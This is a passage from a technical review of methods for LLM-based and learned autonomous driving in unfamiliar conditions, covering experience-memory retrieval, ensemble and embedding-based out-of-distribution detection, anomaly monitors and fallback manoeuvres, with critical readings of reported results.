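The methods above turn past driving into transition probabilities or model weights. A driver built on a large language model can instead store individual situations and look them up. A large language model is a neural network that writes text in response to input text, called a prompt. As a driver, it reads a description of the traffic and replies with an action, such as slowing down.

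Several research groups report that retrieving remembered cases makes a language-model driver much safer. Jia and Li (2026), in *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?*, tested this with stricter controls and found that nine out of ten sets of memories led to more collisions. Their result applies mainly to models that read the cases as text without being retrained. The evidence is better for a method that briefly retrains part of the driving model on similar past failures.

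### The retrieval loop

Wen, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *DiLu*, established the basic design, in which the language model's own parameters never change. The DiLu system works as follows:

1. The software describes the scene in words, using a fixed template. The description gives the position, speed and acceleration of the car and of nearby vehicles.
2. An encoder network turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
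3. The software compares this embedding with those of the stored cases and picks the closest few.
4. It adds these cases to the prompt. Each consists of a scene description, the reasoning that followed and the final decision.
5. The language model writes out its reasoning and chooses to speed up, slow down, keep its speed, or change lane to the left or right.
6. After the drive, the software stores new cases. If the drive was safe, it keeps several key moments. If the car crashed, a second language model explains the mistake and writes a better decision, and the software stores that instead.

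Systems of this kind usually compare two embeddings a and b by cosine similarity:

sim(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a. The similarity is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Picking the closest cases resembles copying the policy of the nearest junction, except that the language model can still make a different decision from those in the retrieved cases.

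Very different situations can be described in similar words. Suppose one description puts the vehicle ahead at 40 metres, with the gap closing at 1 metre per second, and another puts it at 14 metres, with the gap closing at 10 metres per second. The first car would hit the vehicle in 40 seconds and the second in 1.4, but an encoder trained on general text may well place the two descriptions close together because they share almost every word.

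The stored decisions can also be wrong, because DiLu does not check that a corrected decision would have prevented the crash.

The system in *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) writes notes about important objects around the car and rereads them moments later. This helps it track, for example, the order in which vehicles arrived at an all-way stop. The notes describe the current scene and contain nothing from earlier drives.

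### DiLu's results

Wen and colleagues tested DiLu in Highway-env, a simple traffic simulator that gives the software every vehicle's exact position and speed. A drive succeeded if the car made 30 decisions, one per simulated second, without a collision. Without memory, the median drive lasted fewer than five decisions. With 40 stored cases, five of which were included in each prompt, nearly all drives succeeded.

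Some of this gain may have little to do with experience. Any example shows the model what a good answer looks like, and people had written the first five cases by hand. But performance also improved as the memory grew from 5 to 20 and then 40 cases, with the number of cases per prompt held fixed, as one would expect if closer matches help. Each setting had only ten drives, though, and Wen and colleagues did not repeat the test with several memories of the same size and origin.

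They also compared DiLu with a policy trained by reinforcement learning on 600,000 simulated drives. On the four-lane road where both had gained their experience, their success rates were 70% and 69%. On a five-lane road with denser traffic, DiLu succeeded in 35% of drives and crashed in the rest, while the other policy's success rate fell to about 10%. DiLu coped better with the change, perhaps as much because of its language model's general knowledge as its memory.

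Each decision took 5 to 10 seconds, so DiLu could drive only in a simulator that waited for its answers.

### Teaching a model to use its memory

DiLu relies on a general language model to interpret retrieved cases, whereas *MTRDrive* (Luo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trains a vision-language model to use them. Each stored record contains a scene description, the reasoning, the decision, the tools used (such as an object detector) and background data. To find similar records, the software compares camera images by the cosine similarity of their embeddings from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. During reinforcement learning, the model receives a reward for using a relevant record and a smaller reward for leaving out an irrelevant one.

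In the main test, a model trained on ordinary driving had to choose the right combination of speed and path in scenes of roadworks. It did so in 17.3% of scenes without the memory and 33.5% with it. On ordinary driving, the memory raised the figure only from 79.6% to 82.6%.

The roadworks result is less impressive when broken down. The model chose the right path in 48.6% of scenes after its first stage of training, but in only 17.3% after reinforcement learning. Adding the memory brought this back to 44.2%, so for the path it mostly recovered what the previous stage had lost. The improvement in speed decisions, from 36.4% to 72.1%, is more convincing, although several models with no training for this task already scored above 60%. (The middle stage has the same score, 17.3%, for the path alone and for path and speed together. This is possible only if the speed was right every time the path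 was, so one of the figures may be an error.)

The test also measured agreement with reference answers, not whether the car would have driven safely. Another vision-language model had helped write those answers from the images and recorded trajectories. Luo and colleagues do not state which scenes were in the memory. If those scenes included roadworks, the system had experience of the supposedly new condition, even though the model had not trained on it.

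In *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (2025), a vision-language model turns past failures into rules and trajectory-planning programs, which the software retrieves in similar work zones. The method's planned positions were about three times closer to the recorded ones than those of plain vision-language models, though this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the memory from that of the planning code. The researchers also tested the method with a real vehicle in 15 work zones.

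Chen, Jia and Zhong (2026), in *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight*, measured how memory affects answers to multiple-choice questions about traffic scenes. Their trained model answered 72.16% correctly without memory and 75.20% with a memory of past scenes. A summary of the current scene helped more, raising the score to 76.91%. The software never retrieved entries from the scene being tested, because about forty almost identical frames from it could have revealed the answer. This precaution matters for any test of memory, since a system can do well on some benchmarks just by recognising the place.

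### Retraining on similar failures

In *DriveVLA-M0*, Xing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) run a driving model on scenes from its training data or a simulator and store each scene in which its plan scores below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each entry contains the model's internal representation of the scene, its candidate plans, their scores, and the path an expert driver took. The method adds no remembered text to the prompt.

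A separate network computes two embeddings from the front camera image, one for the road layout and one for other road users. It learned them by predicting which areas around the car are road and which contain other road users. Two scenes can therefore match because the road has the same shape, even if a caption would describe them differently.

If a stored failure has a cosine similarity above 0.9 to the current scene, the software retrieves the closest few and, just before planning, trains the model on them for three steps. This training changes only a small set of added weights, which the software resets before the next scene. Retrieval took 15 milliseconds, and the backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights, took 26.

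The researchers tested this on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded scenes. In the version they used for the comparisons below, other traffic does not respond to the car. The score, out of 100, combines collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to collision and comfort.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| No memory | 91.0 |
| Extra training on all the stored failures beforehand | 91.2 |
| Retrieval by the language model's own features | 90.7 |
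| Retrieval by road layout | 91.7 |
| Retrieval by road layout and road users | 92.3 |

The gain of 1.3 points is small, and most of it came from choosing failures that suited the scene, since training on the same failures beforehand achieved little. Retrieval by language features scored slightly worse than no memory. When Xing and colleagues used road layout alone, lowering the similarity threshold to 0.7 reduced the score to 90.4, so retraining on a poor match can evidently do harm.

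With the threshold at 0.99, the score was 89.4, compared with 91.0 for the model without memory. This is hard to explain, because very few scenes should have a match at that threshold, and the model should plan as usual in all the others, which would keep the score close to 91.0. Xing and colleagues attribute the result to the small number of scenes that triggered retraining. That would explain why the gain disappeared, but not why the score fell well below 91.0.

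A larger memory of 10,000 cases, expanded with synthetic scenes, raised the score to 94.1.

### Storing what would have happened

A record of a crash shows that one action failed, but not which action would have worked. In *XMind*, Guo, Dai and colleagues (2026) use a simulator to find out. After a crash, the software returns to the last recorded decision at which the car could still have avoided the collision, then tries every available action in four versions of the traffic, one unchanged and three in which the other vehicles move slightly differently. Each trial lasts 4 seconds, and the software tries two ways of driving after the first action.

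An action counts as recoverable if the car can avoid a collision in all four versions, and as dangerous if it cannot avoid one in at least two. The software stores the case only if it includes both kinds of action, because otherwise the choice of action made no clear difference. It marks the recoverable action with the best balance of progress and risk as preferred.

To find similar cases, the software divides the area around the car into a grid of four rows and three lanes and gives each cell a risk level from 0 to 2. It considers only cases of the same type in which the main danger came from the same direction, and ranks them by how similar their grids and written descriptions are. The language model first decides without access to any stored case. If the preferred action in the best match differs from the model's choice, the model receives the evidence and decides again.

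In one example, a vehicle close ahead posed a high risk and the model at first chose to slow down. In the matching case, moving right had avoided a collision in all four versions of the traffic, while every other action had led to one. The model then moved right instead.

Guo and colleagues tested the system in Highway-env with GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model than the one in DiLu. In dense traffic on five lanes, the success rate was 50% when the prompt described only the present. Adding the last few moments of the current drive raised it to 66.7%, and adding the memory of past drives raised it to 83.3%, so recent history helped as much as past drives did. Over 90 drives, the last two rates correspond to 60 and 75 successes, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

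It is less clear why the memory helped. When the language model's own untested reflections supplied the preferred actions, the success rate was 78.9%, only four fewer successes in 90 drives, and that difference could easily be chance. Retrieval also gives the model a second attempt at its decision. Guo and colleagues did not test whether asking the model again without evidence, or with an unrelated case, would have helped as much.

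Slower driving may also explain part of the new system's advantage over other systems. In the main comparison in dense traffic, it averaged 11.0 metres per second and succeeded in 83.3% of drives, while DiLu averaged 13.3 metres per second and succeeded in 46.7%. RESPOND, an earlier system that also retrieves cases by a grid of risks, was the slowest at 10.6 metres per second and had the second-highest success rate, at 76.7%.

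In tests on recorded traffic, stored cases helped the model on two datasets but not on a third. The researchers compared the risk of the model's decisions with that of the human drivers' decisions at the same moments. On recordings from German motorways, the model reduced the average peak risk by 1.68% without stored cases and by 3.64% with them. On a second dataset, the reductions were 7.43% and 9.12%. On the third, which contained extreme events, the reduction was slightly smaller with stored cases (1.76%) than without them (2.01%).

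### Ten sets of memories

To isolate the effect of memory, Jia and Li changed only the memory and kept the planner's language model, basic prompt and scene encoder the same. The car first drove eight practice episodes and stored cases from them. Jia and Li then froze the memory and tested the car on 100 other episodes of merging traffic, using the same 100 for every method. They used the Highway-env simulator and GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model.

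They tested two main kinds of memory, their own version of DiLu and a graph memory they designed. The graph memory records how vehicles and lanes relate to each other over several seconds and retrieves episodes with similar relations.

With the first set of practice episodes, both memories seemed to help. The car avoided a collision in 51% of episodes without memory, 67% with the DiLu version and 66% with the graph memory.

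Jia and Li repeated the experiment with nine more sets of eight practice episodes. The DiLu version scored between 11% and 37%, and the graph memory between 8% and 48%. Across all ten sets, each memory beat no memory only once. If a set were as likely to help as to harm, the probability of at most one success in ten would be (1 + 10)/2¹⁰ = 11/1,024, or about 1%. On average, each memory lowered the collision-free rate by about 20 percentage points, give or take about 10.

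More practice made the results less variable but did not clearly improve them. With two sets of 40 episodes, the DiLu version scored 54% and 60%, and neither score was reliably different from the score without memory.

Jia and Li also had the language model condense each set into at most eight rules, which they put in every prompt. With the first five sets, the car avoided a collision in 97% or 98% of episodes. With five new sets, it did so in 98%, 33%, 3%, 78% and 23%, so the first five results had made the method look more reliable than it was.

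Condensed lessons have also caused problems outside driving. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* reports that language models consistently rely on raw records of experience but often ignore or misread summaries of it. In the merging test, the model clearly responded to the rules, so the problem was which rules it received.

### Irrelevant text and excessive caution

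Retrieved cases also make the prompt longer, which can change a language model's decisions regardless of what the cases contain. To test this, Jia and Li replaced the memory with irrelevant text. The car then avoided a collision in 80% of episodes, more than with either memory. The text seems to have made the model brake earlier, since the share of early decisions to slow down rose from 33% to 45%.

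The comparison is fairer to the graph memory than to the DiLu version, because the irrelevant text matched the graph memory's total of about 1,040 tokens (words or parts of words) per decision, while the DiLu version used 274. A shorter irrelevant text of 320 tokens scored 73%, which is too close to the DiLu version's 67% to show a difference. Other irrelevant texts scored as low as 59%, so the wording mattered as well as the length.

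The most effective addition was one sentence telling the model to drive defensively and prefer slowing down when uncertain. With it, the model slowed down at almost every decision, and the car avoided a collision in 98% of episodes. A simple script that always slows down also scored 98%.

A car can therefore score well on a measure that counts only collisions by always driving slowly. Jia and Li added a "safe and swift" score, which counts an episode only if the car avoids a collision, finishes in time and averages at least 90% of the mean speed without memory. The table gives the results for the first set of practice episodes.

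| Added to the prompt | No collision | Safe and swift | Mean speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | 40% | 24.2 |
| Cases from the DiLu version | 67% | 67% | 25.6 |
| Cases from the graph memory | 66% | 45% | 23.2 |
| The last four moments of the drive | 75% | 31% | 22.5 |
| Irrelevant text | 80% | 29% | 22.3 |

The DiLu version scored best on this measure and irrelevant text scored worst. With this set, the stored cases made the car both faster and safer, which irrelevant text did not. But an episode with a collision can never count as safe and swift, so the DiLu version can have scored at most 37% with the other nine sets, below the 40% for no memory.

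The minimum speed in this score is also somewhat arbitrary. The script that always slows down averaged 21.0 metres per second, just below the required 21.8 and only 13% slower than the car without memory. Most passengers would accept that delay, given that the car without memory crashed in about half of its merges.

A test exposes excessive caution better if an overcautious driver fails it. Jia and Li built one in which the vehicle ahead brakes lightly twice and then brakes hard. To succeed, the car behind has to slow down in time and then speed up again. A script given the braking sequence in advance could do this, but none of the language-model drivers succeeded in any of the 20 dangerous episodes. The DiLu version crashed in all 20 with one set of memories and was too slow in all 20 with another.

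### How far the negative result applies

Jia and Li's findings come from a simple simulator and mainly from one weak model. With the larger Llama 3.3 70B, every method avoided a collision in at least 90% of merges, so memory could improve little. On reconstructions of 40 recorded events in which another vehicle cut in, GPT-4o-mini scored 87.5% without memory and between 77.5% and 82.5% with it. These differences were too small to show that memory hurt performance.

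The results also depended on how often the model made a decision. In a small exploratory test, the DiLu version raised the collision-free rate by 40 percentage points with one decision every two seconds, but lowered it by 30 points with three decisions a second. Jia and Li, like Wen and colleagues, normally used one decision a second.

Jia and Li's experiment also does not show that DiLu as published fails, because they tested their own versions of rival systems. An early, faulty version of DiLu scored 37.5% instead of 67%, so implementation errors can change the results considerably. Their version of RESPOND failed two of three checks against the original, and they draw no conclusions about the published RESPOND.

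The usual evidence that retrieving remembered situations helps a language-model driver is too weak. A test with a single set of memories can make a harmful method look helpful, and Wen and colleagues tested only ten drives per setting. Guo and colleagues provide the best evidence that remembered text can help, because they used a current model, more drives and cases with tested outcomes. But they did not compare the cases with irrelevant text or rebuild the memory from several separate sets of drives, so they have not ruled out the explanations that Jia and Li found.

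### What carries over to trained systems

The method of Xing and colleagues adds nothing to the prompt, so the findings about irrelevant text and cautious instructions do not apply to it. Slower driving cannot explain the gain in their score, because progress along the route, which the score includes, rose from 87.7 to 89.5. The poorly matched cases partly stood in for irrelevant text, and they lowered the score.

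Luo and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both use models that take retrieved text as input. These models may have been trained to ignore unhelpful cases, but neither group tested this with irrelevant text of the same length.

The performance of all these systems could depend on which memories they store. A memory of 4,000 failures, as in the basic version of Xing and colleagues' system, should vary less than one built from eight episodes, but its contents still depend on where the recorded cars drove and which mistakes the original model made. Developers can check how much the choice matters by dividing their driving records into several parts, building a separate memory from each, and testing the same driving model with each memory.

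## How can a vehicle tell that nothing in its past is close enough?

The experience filter always produces a policy, even when none of its past experience is relevant. Suppose a car has visited only two junctions, and a new one lies at squared distances of 20 and 21 from them. With a length scale of 1, the kernel gives raw similarities of exp(−10) and exp(−10.5), or about 0.000045 and 0.000028. Both are practically zero, but dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.62 and 0.38.

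The weights depend only on the difference between the two squared distances. Junctions at squared distances of 0 and 1 would therefore get the same weights as any other pair whose squared distances differ by 1, even though one of them would match the new junction perfectly. The software needs a separate check for how far the past junctions are from the new one.

### Measuring the distance itself

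The simplest remedy is to check the raw similarities before normalising them, and to blend only if the largest reaches a threshold. With a length scale of 1, a threshold of 0.1 accepts junctions up to a squared distance of about 4.6. As with PATERN's threshold, developers would have to measure how the choice of threshold affects safety.

A Gaussian process replaces the sharp cut-off with a gradual one. It is a statistical model that predicts a quantity at a new point from its values at known points, and gives a variance that shows how uncertain the prediction is. With the same kernel, a prior variance of 1 and a single stored condition measured without error, the variance at distance d is

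1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²).

This is 0 at the stored condition, 0.63 at a squared distance of 1 and almost exactly 1 at a squared distance of 20. Far from all the data, the prediction also returns to a default that the developers chose, such as assuming that other drivers will not yield, rather than to an average of irrelevant junctions.

The variance is a reliable guide only if the kernel is well chosen. With a length scale of 10, the variance is just 0.18 at a squared distance of 20, so the same junction looks fairly familiar. The variance also cannot reflect a feature that the description omits, such as low sun.

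A distance check can also miss inputs that the network failed to learn from its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of traffic-sign recognition software in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the car's operational design domain, while a rare European sign is inside the domain but barely appears in the training data. The network may also have failed to learn a sign for which it had data. A distance check could catch the Chinese sign and the rare one, but it would pass the unlearned sign because the stored data contain close matches.

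### Disagreement among models

Developers can instead train an ensemble, a group of models for the same task with random differences in their starting values or training data, and measure how much their outputs differ. The models tend to agree where they had plenty of data and disagree elsewhere. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) recommends treating disagreement as a proxy for what the models have not learned rather than as a complete measure of abnormality. Models with the same design and data can all make the same mistake.

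Disagreement works well in a simple task. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested it on networks that keep a simulated car in its lane. Their data included more than 250 failures, caused by conditions such as snow and darkness or by faults deliberately added to the networks. The software raised an alarm when disagreement rose above its usual level in normal driving. Ensembles caught most failures several seconds ahead, without any false alarms. They did better than SelfOracle, which checks how accurately a network can reconstruct the camera image.

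### Robust imitative planning

An ensemble can also help a vehicle choose what to do. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) introduced robust imitative planning, which uses disagreement between the ensemble's models both to detect unfamiliar situations and to decide when to prefer a different plan.

Each model in the ensemble learns from recordings of expert driving. Given a scene x and a possible path y, model k returns qₖ(y | x), which measures how likely an expert would be to drive that path. The alarm is the variance of the models' scores for the chosen path:

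u(y) = Varₖ[log qₖ(y | x)].

Filos and colleagues propose two rules for choosing the path. The worst-case rule finds the lowest score each path gets from any model, then picks the path whose lowest score is highest. The averaging rule picks the path with the highest mean score. Both also favour paths that end near the car's next navigation goal.

Suppose a car that has never encountered a roundabout is approaching one, and three models score three paths. The scores are invented, and higher (less negative) is better.

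| Path | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the island | −1 | −2 | −15 | −6 | −15 | 40.7 |
| Around the island at normal speed | −2 | −3 | −7 | −4 | −7 | 4.7 |
| Around the island slowly | −5 | −6 | −4 | −5 | −6 | 0.7 |

A planner using only model 1 would drive across the island. With the averaging rule, it would go around at normal speed, and with the worst-case rule, it would go around slowly. One very bad score still lowers the average a lot because the scores are logarithms. Under the worst-case rule, a bad score from any one model is enough to rule out a path, so one badly trained model can make the plan worse.

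The alarm can also miss a bad path. If all three models scored a path at −20, the variance would be zero, even though, by every model's estimate, an expert would almost never take that path.

The software starts with a candidate path and repeatedly adjusts it to improve its score. Filos and colleagues also tried choosing from 64 fixed paths taken from the training drives. This was 20 times faster and worked equally well in familiar scenes, but it was not useful in unfamiliar ones. If the training town had no roundabouts, for example, the fixed paths may not include a way around one.

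A variant called AdaRIP requests help from a human driver when the variance exceeds a threshold. The car follows the driver's path, and the software adds that path to the training data and updates the models during the drive. Developers set the threshold on separate test data so that the system misses no more than a chosen share of dangerous cases.

### The CARNOVEL tests

Filos and colleagues created CARNOVEL, a set of tests in the CARLA simulator. The models learned from an automatic driver in one town, then drove in places with features the town lacked. The tests covered bends and junctions at unusual angles, hills, roundabouts and busy traffic, with ten runs of each task. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination without an infraction, such as a collision or a broken traffic rule. The table shows the success rate, followed by infractions per kilometre.

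| Test | Single model | Averaging rule | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal turns | 74%; 5.6 | 84%; 7.9 | 87%; 4.9 |
| Hills | 70%; 6.9 | 97.5%; 0.3 | 87.5%; 1.8 |
| Roundabouts | 20%; 6.2 | 38%; 5.5 | 42%; 4.3 |
| Busy town | 47%; 8.5 | 65%; 5.9 | 63%; 3.2 |

(The original table gives the infractions in thousandths per kilometre, but the text gives them per kilometre. Only the second can be right. The 70 runs on abnormal turns covered about 7 kilometres in total, so at a rate of five per thousand kilometres there would have been almost no infractions to count.)

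Both rules succeeded more often than the single model in every test, though even the better rule failed on more than half of the roundabout runs. The infraction rates are much less certain. On abnormal turns, the averaging rule had more infractions than the single model, but the standard errors are about 4 to 6, so the difference may be due to chance.

A new place does not always present new conditions. The single-model planner had almost perfect results on an older CARLA benchmark, where it trained in one town and drove in another, but it struggled in CARNOVEL because the road shapes were new.

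To test whether uncertainty could warn of a crash, the researchers took 50 scenes per method that ended in one and looked at the uncertainty four seconds earlier. They found the ensemble's variance useful for predicting crashes, but did not report what share of crashes it missed. The single model's own score failed as a warning. In some scenes, the ensemble correctly detected the problem, but the car still couldn't find a good path.

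AdaRIP's success rate on the hardest tasks improved as it collected more demonstrations. However, CARLA's automatic driver stood in for the human in these tests, and it always responds immediately. The researchers also acknowledge that the method can forget what it learned earlier and needs many demonstrations.

### Later tests of the alarm

On real driving data, the alarm has done much worse. *Shifts* (2021) introduced a dataset of 600,000 recorded scenes from Yandex's self-driving fleet. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) compares methods on a version of this dataset in which some cities and kinds of weather appear only after training. It measures how often a method scores a random unfamiliar scene above a random familiar one, so guessing gets 50%. Versions of robust imitative planning got between 50.9% and 52.8%.

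Disagreement may still be useful as a warning of crashes. The test measures whether it can identify scenes from a new city or new weather, but a model may predict traffic in a new city well, in which case low disagreement would be correct. However, a developer could not use the variance to establish that the car had left the conditions it was trained in.

De Vita and colleagues' own method scored 71.0%, which means it still ranks nearly three in ten pairs of scenes the wrong way round. It takes the last five seconds of another road user's movement and predicts the second half from the first. It then calculates how strongly the prediction error would push the network to change its internal values. The error alone scored only 51.0%, perhaps because some ordinary movements are hard to predict.

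Combining evidence over time can help. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) builds on CUSUM, a method that subtracts an allowance from each error and keeps a running total that never falls below zero. With an allowance of 1 and an alarm at 3, errors of 2, 2.5 and 2 give totals of 1, 2.5 and 3.5 and set off the alarm, while a single error of 3 gives a total of 2 and does not. Guo and Su found that prediction errors in real traffic switch between a low and a high range, and that adjusting the threshold to the current range reduces detection delays and false alarms.

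Two other studies show how much results can depend on the test. In *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), conventional safety monitors caught at most four of nine unsafe driving plans. In *Lost in Fog* (2026), researchers added noise to camera images and treated a change in the driving model's written reasoning as an alarm. With mild noise, this caught 78.7% of the cases in which the planned path moved by more than 5 metres, with a false-alarm rate of 4.1%. The method caught a smaller share under severe noise, and it requires a clean copy of each image for comparison, which a car on the road does not have.

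### Comparing a scene with ordinary drives

Another kind of detector stores embeddings of ordinary driving and searches them for the closest matches to the present scene, as an experience memory does. It raises an alarm if even those matches are poor.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that detects unfamiliar scenes. One version lists the objects in view, for example "a traffic light on a truck", and uses a language model to turn the list into an embedding. Another embeds the camera image directly. The software scores how much the embedding differs from those of the five closest stored scenes and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. To set the threshold, it scores each stored scene against all the others and chooses the value that 95% of the scores stay below. About 5% of ordinary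 scenes should therefore cause a false alarm, as long as new scenes resemble the stored ones.

The researchers tested this in the CARLA simulator on recreated situations that had confused real cars, such as a stop sign pictured on a billboard or a truck carrying traffic lights. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues, 2025) later used scenes from the same source.

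| Detector | Missed anomalies | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Object list, large embedding model (Sinha and colleagues) | 5% | 5% |
| Object list, small embedding model (Sinha and colleagues) | 31% | 5% |
| Camera image, familiar routes (Sinha and colleagues) | 14% | 5% |
| Camera image, unseen routes (Sinha and colleagues) | 1% | 57% |
| Objects in the image, best version (Ronecker and colleagues) | 56% | 17% |

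The best result comes with an important condition, because the object lists were perfect. A real car would have to recognise the objects first.

The jump from 5% to 57% on unseen routes is the most important result for generalisation. The detector reacted to unfamiliar scenery even when nothing in it was dangerous. The way it sets its threshold may contribute to this. Consecutive images from one drive are almost identical, so each has a near-perfect match and the threshold becomes very strict. Ronecker and colleagues avoid this by leaving out the whole drive when they score an image from it.

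The detector also locates the anomaly within the image by comparing parts of the image separately. In one scene, a simpler version flagged an unfamiliar model of truck but not the traffic lights it was carrying. The best version still missed 83% of the stop signs on billboards, where both objects are familiar and only the combination is odd.

### Checking whether the action makes sense

A vision-language model can judge such combinations without a store of past scenes. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026) propose running one alongside the driving software, with a separate fail-safe system that takes over after an alarm. They cut each check from about 25 seconds to half a second, partly by storing the model's numbers less precisely. One lower-precision version worked reasonably on still images but caught only 10.6% of anomalies in video,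 so developers need to test the exact version that will run in the car.

The same group then looked for wrong responses by the car rather than strange scenes. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026), the model processes the start of a video, determines what the car should do, and compares this with what the car did. Braking for a stop sign on a billboard counts as an anomaly, but driving past it does not.

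On 235 computer-generated clips, the system missed 25 of 110 anomalies and raised 15 false alarms in 125 normal clips. A simpler version, which judged the video in one step, missed 51 anomalies and raised nine false alarms. A variant that the researchers analysed in more detail caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are the more dangerous kind of mistake. That variant took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel about 650 metres. This is too slow to prevent a crash, but the method could help developers review recordings.

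### A fast alarm and a slower decision

Dangerous scenes are rare, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector misses 5% of dangerous scenes and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe ones. Only about one alarm in 530 would be real.

Sinha and colleagues therefore use the detector only to trigger a slower check, in which a language model reasons about whether the anomaly is dangerous and chooses a response. The detector's small embedding model takes 0.028 seconds and the large one 0.32, and detecting the objects adds 0.025 seconds. Given written descriptions of an air taxi's surroundings, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous cases and 10% of harmless ones. If the same rates applied to the car and the two stages made independent errors, about one in 60 of the remaining alarms would be real, and the share of missed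 dangers would rise from 5% to about 15%.

The reasoning took 3.1 seconds on average with GPT-3.5 and 18.9 with GPT-4, both running on remote computers. A car at 50 km/h travels 43 metres in 3.1 seconds. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that the time spent on diagnosis may cause the collision that the diagnosis was meant to prevent.

Because the language model takes time to answer, the software of Sinha and colleagues continuously plans several fallbacks that all begin with the same movements. These shared movements last as long as the model may need to answer, so the vehicle can still carry out whichever fallback the model chooses. In practice, the vehicle usually slows down while it waits. In 500 simulated drone flights, the drone always reached the chosen fallback, compared with 23% of flights when the planner ignored the delay. Reaching the fallback is no longer guaranteed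 if the answer arrives late, and the researchers leave the choice of a default for that case to future work.

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does its slow reasoning before any alarm. During normal operation, language models identify possible places to stop and list hazards to avoid on the way. For a car, one such place might be an empty hard shoulder. On a drone, finding the places took 5.8 seconds and listing the hazards took up to 15.7 seconds. After an alarm, checking for hazards took 0.011 seconds and planning a route took 1.28 seconds. The method does not yet cover moving targets, such as a gap in the next lane.

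### Slowing, stopping and asking for help

Slowing down is often a good first response because it helps even if the software has not identified what is wrong. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 5 from 30 km/h. At the lower speed, it also covers less ground while a slower check runs.

Stopping abruptly can cause a crash. Suppose another car follows 14 metres behind at 50 km/h, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the first car brakes at 7 m/s², it stops after 14 metres. The follower then has 28 metres to stop but needs 35, even if it brakes equally hard. If the first car instead brakes at 3 m/s², the follower can stop in time, but the first car now needs 32 metres, which is too far if the hazard is real and close. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that emergency braking can reduce collisions but creates a risk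 of rear-end crashes if it happens too often.

A stationary car can be dangerous too, for example just past a blind bend, on a railway crossing or in the way of a fire engine. At the example junction, waiting at the stop line does little harm, so the car can respond even to a weak alarm. Halfway through the turn, stopping would leave it across the path of oncoming traffic, and finishing the turn may be safer. The right fallback therefore depends on both what caused the alarm and where the car is at the time.

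The dataset paper *Shifts* suggests that an uncertain vehicle could ask a remote operator for help. This suits a car that has already stopped somewhere safe. If an operator needed ten seconds to understand the scene, a car still travelling at 50 km/h would cover 139 metres before getting an answer. The car therefore needs a fallback it can carry out alone, particularly where the mobile connection is poor.

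Developers should test an alarm together with the response it triggers. *RESCUE* (2026) did this for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements. It compared what happened with and without an intervention across 1,562 episodes and more than 128,000 simulated alternatives. Some monitors predicted failures well but still did more harm than good once the researchers counted false alarms, poor timing and the drawbacks of intervening. In the example above, where one alarm in 60 is real, stopping at every alarm is worthwhile only if the benefit of avoiding one accident outweighs the drawbacks of 60 stops. Slowing down slightly is much easier to justify than stopping in a traffic lane.

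## How is driving in unseen conditions tested?

Researchers leave a condition out of the training data and then test the driving policy in it. The results often overstate how well the policy drives, because information about the test places gets into the training data or because a car can raise some scores by not moving.

### Choosing what to leave out

Researchers often leave a whole place out of the training data and test the policy there. *LangProp* (2024), for example, describes a benchmark in the CARLA simulator that uses Towns 2 and 5 only for testing. A new town changes the road layout, the surroundings and the traffic all at once, so it can expose a weakness nobody thought to look for, but a failure there does not show which change caused it. A new town may also contain nothing that is new to the policy, as the CARNOVEL tests showed. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) distinguishes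 new streets in a familiar city from a new city, which is usually harder.

If researchers leave one kind of weather out of training but test on the same roads, they can more easily tell what caused a drop in performance. They then need to check that the simulator's rain makes the road slippery, because if it only makes the road look wet, the test covers only what the camera sees.

Given a list of conditions, researchers can leave out each one in turn, train on the rest, and test on the one left out. For the 18 kinds of junction that Yildiz and colleagues used, this takes 18 rounds of training. The test is fairly easy because leaving out the example junction still leaves five other kinds with aggressive drivers in the training data. Leaving out whole groups of conditions tests other kinds of novelty.

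| Left out of training | Kinds of junction left | Novelty tested |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of junction | 17 | A new combination with close neighbours |
| All with both a blocked view and aggressive drivers | 15 | Two known features that never occurred together |
| All with medium traffic | 12 | A value between known values |
| All with aggressive drivers | 12 | A value beyond the known range |

None of these tests can reveal the effect of a feature missing from the description, such as low sun.

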